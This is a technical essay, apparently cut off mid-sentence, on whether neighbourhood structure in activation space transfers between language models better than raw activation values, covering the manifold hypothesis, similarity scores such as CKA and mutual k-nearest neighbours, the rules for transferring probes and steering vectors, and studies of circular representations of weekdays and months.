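# Do neighbourhoods transfer between neural networks better than activation values?

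## Activations, manifolds and what the hypothesis claims

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Two networks trained separately produce different lists for the same sentence, even when they do much the same job. According to one hypothesis, much of the geometry is still common to both. A concept such as the days of the week would trace a curve of similar shape in each network, and both networks would place the same inputs close together. A tool that relies on which inputs lie near each other might then transfer between networks more easily than one that relies on the numbers themselves. The hypothesis combines several claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

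### Activations and their coordinates

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At every layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is an activation, and its entries are the activation values. The vector's length depends on the model. Vauban's software documentation page *Activation Geometry* gives a length of 1,536 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3,072 for Llama-3.2-3B.

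In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass along a vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes it as the running sum of all previous layers' outputs. To get a single activation for a whole sentence, researchers have to choose which tokens' vectors to use. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, take the vector at the last token, while *Linear Probes Transfer* averages the vectors at the last eight.

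The individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. Suppose a toy model A has activations of two numbers, the first of which tracks how positive a review is, and one review gives (3, 1). Model B is a copy of A with every activation rotated a quarter turn, so the same review gives (−1, 3), and with the next layer's weights adjusted to cancel the rotation. B's outputs then equal A's on every input, but anyone who reads B's first number as a measure of how positive the review is gets −1 instead of 3. Training corrects a network through its outputs, so it does little to favour A's arrangement over B's, and the random starting weights help determine which one emerges. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts from a similar thought experiment, in which two language models give identical outputs on all inputs but may differ arbitrarily in architecture, initialisation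 and weights.

Real pairs of models differ by more than a rotation. If one model's activation has 1,536 entries and the other's has 3,072, a rule that weights the entries of the first can't be applied to the second. The scale can also differ. Sadeghi and Becker measured the variance of activation values among texts of the same class, averaged over the dimensions. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model with 12 billion.

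Transfer is easier between models with a common ancestor. *Linear Probes Transfer* applies a detector from a base model, unchanged, to the same layer of that model's successors. Transfer between models with separate origins first requires working out how their coordinates relate.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe detects one property by multiplying each activation value by a weight and adding up the results. For an activation *h* and weights *w*, the score is *w*·*h*, and a high score means that the property is probably present. To find the weights, a researcher collects texts with known labels, records the activations and fits a simple classifier. The classifier is kept simple because a powerful one might work out the property by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model under study.

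*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell later used classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. However, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes fail on changes as simple as negation, which suggests that the probes had learned something that only correlates with truth in the training examples. Engineers can also leave a probe running while a model is in use to flag unwanted content or behaviour, and such a probe is called a monitor.

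A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that researches how networks work inside, describes the usual way to make one, using truthfulness as the example. The average activation for several false statements is subtracted from the average for similar but true ones. Adding this vector should make the model more truthful. In Sadeghi and Becker's version, the new activation is *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*, where *h* is the original activation, ‖*h*‖ is its length, *w* is the steering direction with its length set to 1, and *a* is the steering strength.

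The best probe and the best steering vector for a concept generally point in different directions. The difference between two averages doesn't account for how widely the examples scatter around each average, whereas a good probe gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous family of directions between these two extremes and tested it on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked best at the best probing direction or closer to the difference of averages. So "moving a concept" from one model to another can mean transferring the direction that best detects it or the direction that best steers it.

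Both tools start from a concept that somebody has chosen. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts without being told which to look for. It is a small network that engineers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, write it in two steps:

*f* = σ(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ)

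*x̂* = *fW*_d + *b*_d

Here *x* is the activation. The first step computes a list *f* of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, and σ keeps the large ones and sets the rest to zero. The second step multiplies each dictionary direction, a row of *W*_d, by its strength and adds up the results. Training rewards a rebuilt vector *x̂* that is close to *x* and a list *f* that is mostly zeros. The dictionary has far more entries (32,768 in some of Chen and colleagues' runs) than the activation has dimensions. Ideally each entry stands for something a person can name, such as the Eiffel Tower or text in Arabic.

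This design is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction and that the concept can be present to a greater or lesser degree. Some concepts, such as years and colours, fit this hypothesis badly because they have ordered values rather than simply being present or absent.

### Manifolds in data and in activations

A hiking trail that zigzags up a mountain is a one-dimensional manifold because, however much it bends, any short stretch looks like a straight line close up. Describing a walker's position in space takes three numbers (latitude, longitude and altitude), but if you know the walker is on the trail, you need only the distance along it from the car park. The surface of the mountain is a two-dimensional manifold. "Near" can mean two things on the trail, since two walkers on either side of a hairpin bend may be ten metres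 apart in a straight line but half a kilometre apart along the trail.

Researchers applied the manifold hypothesis to data long before they applied it to activations. In this older sense, the hypothesis is that natural data fill few of the dimensions available to them. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives as examples pictures of a three-dimensional object under changing light and camera positions, and the sounds of speech. Physical laws typically limit how such data can vary. A photograph may have a million pixels, but if only the lamp moves, their values change together. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) constructs an example in which a single angle controls an image, so the images trace a one-dimensional curve. The curve stays one-dimensional even when a higher resolution adds pixels.

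Unlike the claim about data, the claim about activations concerns vectors that a network computes, and it usually covers one concept at a time. Curved data don't guarantee curved activations, since a network could straighten the curve or cut it up. The claim also doesn't require data that vary smoothly, as photographs of a scene do when a lamp moves. It can apply to text, which is a string of separate symbols.

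Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a precise version. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For example, the values could be the years from 1900 to 1999, and the distance the number of years between them. Their first hypothesis is that each value corresponds to exactly one direction in activation space, and that the correspondence is continuous. For features like years or calendar dates, it follows that the activations are connected in the same way as the values. The years form a curve and the calendar dates form a loop, though either may be bent or stretched.

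Modell and colleagues tested this on activations from layer 7 of GPT2-small, a small, early language model, after using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part that represents years of the twentieth century. The points formed a winding curve. The researchers linked each point to its nearest neighbours, measured each year's distance from 1900 along those links, and compared the resulting order with the calendar. The rank correlation was 0.97 by one standard measure and above 0.99 by another, where 1 means identical order.

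A straight line could hold a hundred years in order, but Modell and colleagues suggest that the curve winds because this lets later layers compute more. A weighted sum can recover the year from a simple arc, and if the curve bends through further dimensions, other weighted sums can also recover more complicated functions of the year. This also explains how linear probes can succeed on curved structures.

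The bends cause more trouble for steering. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives in a valley, and found that the activations for different car positions lay along a string-like curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled on the way or the car jumped to another place. Such a simple simulation is a favourable setting because only one quantity varies and we know which one it is.

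Curves are also awkward for sparse autoencoders. Goodfire describes a language model in which words that roughly rhyme with "-ore" form a structure. The autoencoder covered this structure with 23 dictionary entries, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and none of the labels mentioned rhyme.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) provides evidence against the broadest form of the claim. It examines the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer acts on them. The paper lists tokens, including "Georgia" and "Environmental", at which a statistical test rejected the hypothesis, with separate lists for models such as Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. So a model's whole vocabulary probably doesn't form a single manifold. The years of a century may still lie on a curve, which is all the narrower claim requires.

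### Four claims and their rivals

The hypothesis in full comes to four claims, and the numbers below stay with them from here on.

1. The activations for a concept lie on a manifold of few dimensions.
2. The shapes of these manifolds recur across separately trained models.
3. Models agree on which inputs are neighbours more than they agree on distances or on activation values.
4. Tools built on neighbours therefore transfer between models better than tools built on values.

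Modell and colleagues' theory is a formal version of claim 1. Goodfire makes the broadest versions of claims 1 and 2, applying them "across models, modalities, and domains". *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) supports claim 2 for concepts of time, where the best-fitting shape was the same in every model family examined. Claim 3 comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They call their version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It covers representations but not tools, so claim 4 goes further.

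Each claim can hold while the next one fails. One model might lay out the twentieth century on a single curve and another on ten separate pieces, one per decade. Claim 1 would then be true of both models, but claim 2 would be false. Two models might also both arrange the months in a loop, one in calendar order and the other alphabetically. The shapes would match but the neighbours would differ, so claim 2 would be true and claim 3 false. Claim 3 would also fail if the two loops were exact copies apart from a rotation, because the distances would match as perfectly as the neighbours. A very strong form of claim 2 therefore conflicts with claim 3. Claim 3 could also be true of models that contain no manifolds, since any cloud of points has nearest neighbours.

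The step from claim 3 to claim 4 is the least secure. A probe needs weights and a steering vector needs a direction, and a list of neighbours supplies neither. Showing that neighbours transfer better than raw activation values also proves very little, because raw values are useless in another model, as the quarter turn showed. An engineer would first fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, then use it to transfer the probe or steering vector. Claim 4 is of practical interest only if using neighbours works better than this method.

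Three rival views explain the similarities between models differently:

- Models share only coarse categories and arrange the detail within each category in their own ways, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue for models of images and text.
- Activation values do carry over, once somebody has fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by adding a fixed vector), which is the assumption that Chen and colleagues work from.
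- The shared geometry lies in the outputs, a view that draws on Lee and Kondor's proof that, under standard conditions, models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an affine map.

People who build safety tools need to know which view is right, because laboratories replace their models often and each probe or sparse autoencoder is built for a particular model. The post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* points out that every new model also needs its own activation oracle, a model trained to read another model's activations. Retraining takes computing time, though Chen and colleagues cut the computation for a new sparse autoencoder by 30 to 50 per cent by starting from one transferred from a smaller model. Retraining also takes labelled examples from the new model, which may not exist. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) addresses this by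 translating steering vectors from a model that has labels. A badly transferred monitor can fail without any visible sign, because it still produces a score for every input. An operator who sees no alarms cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model is behaving well or the monitor is reading the wrong direction.

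## What a change of coordinates preserves

The quarter turn that separated models A and B changed the activation values but preserved every distance between activations. Other changes of coordinates preserve less, so the kind of change that separates two models determines what they still share and which tools transfer between them.

### From rotation to bending

A rotation multiplies every activation *h* by a matrix *Q* for which *QᵀQ* is the identity matrix. This preserves inner products, because (*Qu*)·(*Qv*) = *uᵀQᵀQv* = *u*·*v*. Lengths, distances and angles depend only on inner products, so they stay the same too. Reflections and reorderings of the entries meet the same condition. Uniform scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number. This multiplies all distances by that number, so their order stays the same and each input keeps its nearest neighbours.

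A general invertible linear map multiplies activations by a matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. It can stretch one direction and squeeze another, and it generally preserves neither distances nor angles, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out. But straight lines stay straight, and every weighted sum of the old values is also a weighted sum of the new ones. So if a linear probe could read a property before the change, another linear probe can read it afterwards.

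Smooth bending means any continuous, reversible distortion. A loop stays a loop, and points along a curve keep their order. But a straight line may become curved, and then a property that could be computed with one weighted sum may need a more complicated formula.

| Change | Distances | Nearest neighbours | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | kept | kept | kept, with new weights |
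| Uniform scaling | all multiplied by one number | kept | kept, with new weights |
| Adding a fixed vector | kept | kept | kept, with a new threshold |
| General invertible linear map | changed | may change | kept, with new weights |
| Smooth bending | changed | may change | may be lost |

Researchers disagree about which of these changes a measure of similarity should ignore. One argument is that it should ignore every invertible linear map, because the network's next layer could undo the map, as it did the quarter turn. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reject this for two reasons. They prove that such a measure can't tell one set of activations from another once each activation has at least as many entries as there are inputs. With 1,000 texts and 3,072 entries, there is so much room that a linear map can carry almost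 any arrangement of the points onto any other. (For the same reason, a map fitted on too few texts can match those texts perfectly even between unrelated models, so only new texts can test it.)

Their other reason is that stretching affects training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In their experiments, image networks trained from different random starting weights had similar main directions of variation, and therefore similar distances. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure should stay the same under rotation and uniform scaling but change under other linear maps.

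In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) study a network simple enough for proofs. It compresses each input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another, which can undo any invertible linear change to the compressed values. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the random starting weights determine how much the coordinates stretch, and more data doesn't remove the difference between two runs. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the stretching the same in every run on the same data, so the coordinates differ only by a rotation. Several of the predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's conditions, so we have to measure how far real language models are stretched relative to one another.

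### Four similarity scores

To compare two models, a researcher runs the same *n* inputs through both and records the activations in two tables, *X* for model A and *Y* for model B, with one row per input. A similarity score then reduces the two tables to one number.

The **mutual k-nearest-neighbour score** compares lists of neighbours. Write *N*ᴬ(*i*) for the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in model A, and *N*ᴮ(*i*) for the *k* nearest in model B. The score is the average share they have in common:

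mutual k-NN = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

The score is 1 if every input has the same *k* neighbours in both models and 0 if no input has any neighbours in common between the two. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argued that capable models converge on a common representation, used *k* = 10. The choice of *k* matters because, as Koepke and colleagues note, the score automatically rises to 1 as *k* approaches the size of the gallery, the set of inputs searched for neighbours.

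"Nearest" can mean the smallest distance or the smallest angle. The two give the same neighbours if every activation has length 1, since then ‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2*u*·*v*. On raw activations they can differ. Adding a fixed vector to every activation doesn't change which activations are nearest by distance, but it can change which are nearest by angle.

The score ignores how far away the neighbours are, their order within the list, and everything outside it. To see how much the distances matter, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give each shared neighbour a weight instead of counting it as 1:

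weight = exp(−|log *d*ᴬ − log *d*ᴮ| / τ)

Here *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ are the distances to that neighbour in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in the same model. τ sets the tolerance for differences between them. If a shared neighbour is twice as far away in one model as in the other, it counts for a half at τ = 1 and for almost nothing at τ = 0.01. When τ is very large, the score is close to the plain score.

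**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, uses all pairs of inputs. In its usual linear form, the researcher first subtracts from each column of *X* and *Y* that column's average, and then computes

CKA = ‖*XᵀY*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ ‖*YᵀY*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same number comes from listing the inner products of all pairs of activations in each model and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, uniform scaling and the addition of a fixed vector. It also gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Two models that place the same clusters far apart but shuffle the points inside each cluster could score near 1 on CKA and poorly on neighbours. Unrelated models can score above 0 by chance, which is why Gröger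 and colleagues calibrate their scores.

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each model and computes the rank correlation ρ of the two lists:

RSA = ρ(*D*ᴬ, *D*ᴮ)

RSA compares only the ranks of distances, so with ordinary distances its score is unaffected by rotation, uniform scaling or any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. However, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) states that the invariance to rotation depends on the choice of dissimilarity. The original version of RSA used one minus the correlation between two activations. Computing that correlation involves subtracting the average of each activation's entries, and a rotation changes this average. A rotation can therefore change the score that the default form of RSA gives two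 models.

**Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one set of points until it fits the other as closely as possible, and reports what is left over:

*d* = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖

A distance of 0 means a perfect fit. The formula ignores only rotation and reflection. To ignore position and size too, researchers first centre both tables and scale each to size 1, after which the distance can't exceed √2, or about 1.41.

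If two networks agree perfectly on CKA, all their distances match up to one common factor, so all neighbours match too. But matching neighbours don't guarantee a high CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that distorting the distances without changing their order, which keeps every list of neighbours the same, can push CKA close to 0 if the inputs vary in few directions compared with their number.

### A probe that transfers while the neighbours change

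Suppose a source model places three inputs at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2), and a target model differs from it by the map (*x*, *y*) → (4*x*, *y*). The target then places the same inputs at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,2).

In the source, the origin's nearest neighbour is the second point, at distance 1. In the target, the second point is at distance 4 and the third is at distance 2, so the third becomes the origin's nearest neighbour. The other two points have the origin as their nearest neighbour in both models. With *k* = 1, the overlaps are 0, 1 and 1, and the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is their mean, 2/3.

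A probe that reads *x* has weights (1,0) in the source. In the target, the weights (1/4,0) give (1/4)·4*x* = *x*, so each input gets the same score as in the source. The probe transfers without loss, although a third of the neighbours have changed.

Shi and colleagues prove a condition, for their simple network, under which an invertible linear map can't change a point's *k* nearest neighbours. The neighbours stay the same if the squared distance to the (*k*+1)th neighbour, divided by the squared distance to the *k*th, is larger than the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the map multiplies squared distances. In the example those factors range from 1 to 16, so a distance ratio above 16 would be enough, but the origin's is only 4. At *k* = 10, on manifolds of moderate dimension, Shi and colleagues put the typical distance ratio only a few per cent above 1. Typical neighbours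 are therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the map stretches all directions almost equally. They may also stay the same when the condition isn't met, since it allows for the worst case.

### Neighbours that agree while the probe fails

Now suppose the source places seven inputs on a semicircle, every 30 degrees from 0 to 180, and the target places them in the same order on a straight line, equally spaced. In both models, the two nearest neighbours of an inner point are the points on either side of it, and those of an end point are the next two along, so the *k* = 2 score is 1. RSA is also 1, because in both models the distance between two points increases with the number of steps between them.

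A probe on the semicircle can pick out the middle three points by their height. On a semicircle of radius 1, their heights are 0.87, 1 and 0.87, while the other four are no higher than 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. On the line, a linear probe's score can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat from one end to the other, so any threshold that the middle three exceed is also exceeded by at least one end point. AUROC, a standard measure of a detector's performance, is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The probe on the semicircle has an AUROC of 1, while no linear probe on the line does better than 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing.

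The formulas above give these scores for the two examples:

| | Three points, stretched | Semicircle and line |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | 0.67 (*k* = 1) | 1 (*k* = 2) |
| RSA, ordinary distances | 0.50 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes distance, after centring and scaling | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Does the linear probe transfer? | yes, exactly | no |

By all four measures, the semicircle and the line are the more similar pair, but the linear probe transfers only between the other two models. So even in two dimensions, neither agreement on neighbours nor perfect transfer of a linear probe guarantees the other.

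A detector that labels each input from the labels of its nearest neighbours gives the reverse result. It would assign the same labels on the semicircle and on the line, but in the stretched example it would copy the origin's label from the second point in one model and from the third point in the other. It therefore makes little sense to call neighbourhoods or activation values "more transferable" without specifying the tool being transferred.

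Bending can also change a point's nearest neighbours. If the same seven points lie 50 degrees apart on a longer arc, the two ends are 60 degrees apart across the gap. Each end then becomes one of the other's two nearest neighbours, and the score against the straight line falls to 6/7.

### The transfer rules for steering vectors and probes

Suppose an affine map turns source activations into target activations, at least approximately: *h*ᴮ ≈ *Mh*ᴬ + *b*. A steering vector δ changes *h*ᴬ to *h*ᴬ + δ. Applying the map to the changed activation gives

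*M*(*h*ᴬ + δ) + *b* = (*Mh*ᴬ + *b*) + *M*δ

The bracket on the right is the unsteered target activation, so the target's steering vector is *M*δ. The fixed vector *b* plays no part.

A probe has to go the other way. It expects a source activation, but the target supplies only *h*ᴮ. A reverse map, *h*ᴬ ≈ *Nh*ᴮ + *c*, reconstructs what the probe needs, and the score becomes

*w*·(*Nh*ᴮ + *c*) = (*Nᵀw*)·*h*ᴮ + *w*·*c*

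The target's probe weights are therefore *Nᵀw*, the old weights multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The last term, *w*·*c*, is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which inputs score highest. But a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score needs its threshold adjusted by that amount.

If *M* has an inverse, *N* can be that inverse. This follows the general rule in Lee and Kondor, who move a probe *f* through a change of coordinates *g* by undoing the change before applying *f*: *f*′ = *f* ∘ *g*⁻¹. A map between models of different widths has no exact inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit the forward and reverse maps separately, by regression on neutral text, while Chen and colleagues train the two maps together so that they nearly undo each other.

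In the stretched example, *M* multiplies *x* by 4 and *N* divides it by 4. In the source, the steering vector (1,0) moves the origin onto the second point. Its transferred version, (4,0), does the same in the target. The probe (1,0) becomes (1/4,0), as before.

Applying the steering rule to that probe would give (4,0), which scores every input sixteen times too high but still ranks them correctly. With a probe that reads *x* + *y*, the same mistake also changes the ranking. The probe's weights (1,1) should become (1/4,1), which gives the three points their original scores of 0, 1 and 2. The steering rule would instead give (4,1) and scores of 0, 16 and 2, putting the second point above the third.

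The two rules can also map a single direction to two different ones. In the source, (1,1) could serve as both a probe and a steering vector. In the target, the probe is (1/4,1) and the steering vector is (4,1), about 62 degrees apart. Adding the steering vector still raises the probe's score by 2, as it did in the source. The two rules give the same result for a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation matrix is its inverse. Sadeghi and Becker use a rotation as a control to check whether the choice of rule matters.

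Neither rule fixes the probe on the semicircle. The best linear reconstruction of height from a position on the line is a constant, because the height rises and then falls symmetrically. The reverse map therefore carries no information about height, and the transferred weights are zero. A steering vector that points straight up also becomes zero under the best forward map. The fit between real models would rarely fail so completely, so the failure would be harder to notice.

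A curved map *F* could carry the semicircle onto the line exactly, but then no single matrix would convert a steering vector correctly at every point. For a small push δ, *F*(*h* + δ) ≈ *F*(*h*) + *J*(*h*)δ, where *J*(*h*) is the matrix that best approximates how *F* changes near *h*. At the top of the semicircle, a small push to the right moves the input along the line. At either end, where the curve runs vertically, the same push points off the curve, and a vertical push moves the input along the line instead.

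## The view that the same shapes recur in different models

The semicircle and the line were toy examples, but researchers have found curves in working language models too. A curve in one model supports claim 1, that the activations for a concept lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Supporting claim 2, that the shapes recur, requires measuring the same concept in separately trained models, which several of the best-known studies don't do.

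### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to find circles for the days of the week and the months. An autoencoder is likely to describe a circle with many dictionary entries, each pointing to a different part of it. Two entries would be enough, since a circle lies in two dimensions, but both would have to be active at once for most days, and training penalises that. The many entries point in similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped entries by the angle between them. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's entries alone and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most.

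In GPT-2 small, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order, as did those for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. So as not to rely only on visual inspection, Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how hard it was to split their points into simpler features. Points split easily when the features vary independently, as latitude and longitude do, or when no two apply at once, as with breeds of dog. The weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for difficulty. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

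To test whether the circles affect what models do, the researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent task for months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 143. The researchers then fitted a linear probe that reads an activation's position on the circle, moved that position to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in a whole activation from another prompt, so the models relied mostly on the position on the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

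How researchers find a circle also affects how well it transfers, even between layers of one model. Engels and colleagues took a plane from the autoencoder at layer 8 of Mistral and used it to intervene at layer 6, where it worked slightly better than at layer 8. A circular probe fitted directly to layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6.

### What distance along a curve means

The first hypothesis of Modell and colleagues, that each value of a concept corresponds to one direction, determines how the points connect but not how far apart they lie. Their second hypothesis covers distance. Suppose two values of a concept are a small distance *d* apart, for instance two dates a few days apart. The cosine similarity of their directions should then depend only on *d*, and fall as *d* grows:

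cosine similarity = *g*(*d*²), with *g*′(0) < 0

Each direction has length 1, so the squared straight-line distance between the two is 2 − 2*g*(*d*²). For small *d*, *g*(*d*²) is about 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², which makes the straight-line distance about √(−2*g*′(0)) · *d*. The factor in front of *d* is the same everywhere on the curve. Adding up many short steps gives the theorem:

length along the manifold = √(−2*g*′(0)) × length in the concept

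If the stretch of curve from 1 January to 1 February is 3 units long, every other 31-day stretch is also 3 units long, however the curve bends. Straight-line distances between far-apart dates may differ even when the dates are separated by the same number of days.

Modell and colleagues tested this with the routes between nearest neighbours they had used to check the order of the years. For dates, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Route lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted round the calendar. Colours in the same model lay in a loop ordered by hue, but the distances fitted less well. In both cases the researchers first had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions, and the dimensions they left out often showed clear structure too.

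The years in GPT-2 small failed the test at first because recent years lay further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is nearly six times the gap between 1900 and 1901. Because they chose this scale after the simpler one failed, the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it would be if they had predicted the scale in advance.

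The logarithm also suggests how two models could share a shape but not its distances. A model released later might space the years of the century differently but keep them in order, so each year would have mostly the same neighbours at different distances. Claim 3 predicts this pattern, but Modell and colleagues tested the distances for each concept in only one model, so their results can't show whether it occurs.

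Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the current line, which the text never states. A model needs this count to predict line breaks in text with lines of a fixed width. When the researchers averaged the model's activations at each count, the averages traced a curve in a few dimensions. This evidence again comes from a single model.

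### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering should follow the curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and kept the 64 directions with the most variation. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points, one per day, and drew a smooth closed curve through them.

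They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For each question, the model assigns a probability to each day, and the researchers put all the remaining probability into an eighth class. They averaged these lists by answer, took the square root of every entry and drew a smooth curve through the seven results. The square roots turn a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Hellinger distance, into an ordinary distance:

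*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2

Suppose the aim is to move the model's answer from Tuesday to Friday. Ordinary steering goes in a straight line from one day's average activation *h*₀ to the other's, *h*₁. Manifold steering interpolates between their positions on the first curve, *u*₀ and *u*₁, and turns each position back into an activation with the function *s* that describes the curve:

straight line: (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *th*₁

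manifold: *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *tu*₁)

As *t* rises from 0 to 1, the activation moves from the first day to the second. At 50 points along each path, the researchers inserted the activation into the model and recorded the output probabilities. On the curved path, the most likely answer changed to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

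They repeated this with months of the year, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each task, the correlations in the table show how closely distances between activations match distances along the output curve, with the activation distances measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line. The last two columns show how far steering pushed the outputs away from the output curve, so lower is better.

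| Task | Prompts | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, manifold steering | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also worked backwards, picking a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. For weekdays, their *R*² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ages gave the weakest result, 0.47 compared with 0.24.

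The comparison between manifold steering and straight-line steering isn't quite even. Manifold steering changed only the 64 directions that the researchers had kept, while straight-line steering overwrote each prompt's whole activation. Some of the extra disruption from straight-line steering may come from that overwriting rather than from the straight path. The tasks are also favourable because the concept is itself the answer, so it appears directly in the output probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and other abstract concepts to future work, though these matter most for safety tools. Every language experiment used a Llama 3.1 model, so the results don't show whether a second model family has the same curves.

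### Comparisons across model families

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling tests which of several proposed shapes best fits a model's activations for a concept. A researcher proposes the shapes, such as a line, a circle and a set of separate clusters, and each implies certain distances between the concept's values. For example, December and January are neighbours on a circle but lie at opposite ends of a line. For each shape, the method fits a linear projection of the activations to match these distances as closely as possible, then selects the shape with the smallest error. The evidence mentioned earlier that model families agree on concepts of time comes from this method, which can only choose among the proposed shapes. Even when it selects a circle for two models, the circle could be bent differently in each, or its points could be spaced differently.

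The order of the weekdays also recurs across models. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the activations for each day in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. For every curve they fitted, the shortest loop through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. Seven points can be arranged round a loop in 360 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random arrangement would have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. The agreement between the three models is therefore unlikely to be chance. The spacing is less regular, at least in Llama, where adjacent days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart.

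*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 23 models from six families. The researchers placed about 300 words in identical short prompts, recorded the activations at each word and compared the models using CKA, the score based on all pairwise inner products. The score stayed above 0.7 between layers at the same relative depth for most of the model pairs they plotted.

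They also studied how context moves a word's activation. In one prompt the model is "thinking of the following concept", and in another it is thinking of the feelings the word evokes. The difference between the two activations is the word's shift. No single direction accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in these shifts, so one steering vector could reproduce only a small part of it. Hu and colleagues then tested whether relations between shifts in one model could predict shifts in another. With about 1,000 words, they set aside a fifth and predicted the shift of each of those words, *w*, from the remaining words *j*:

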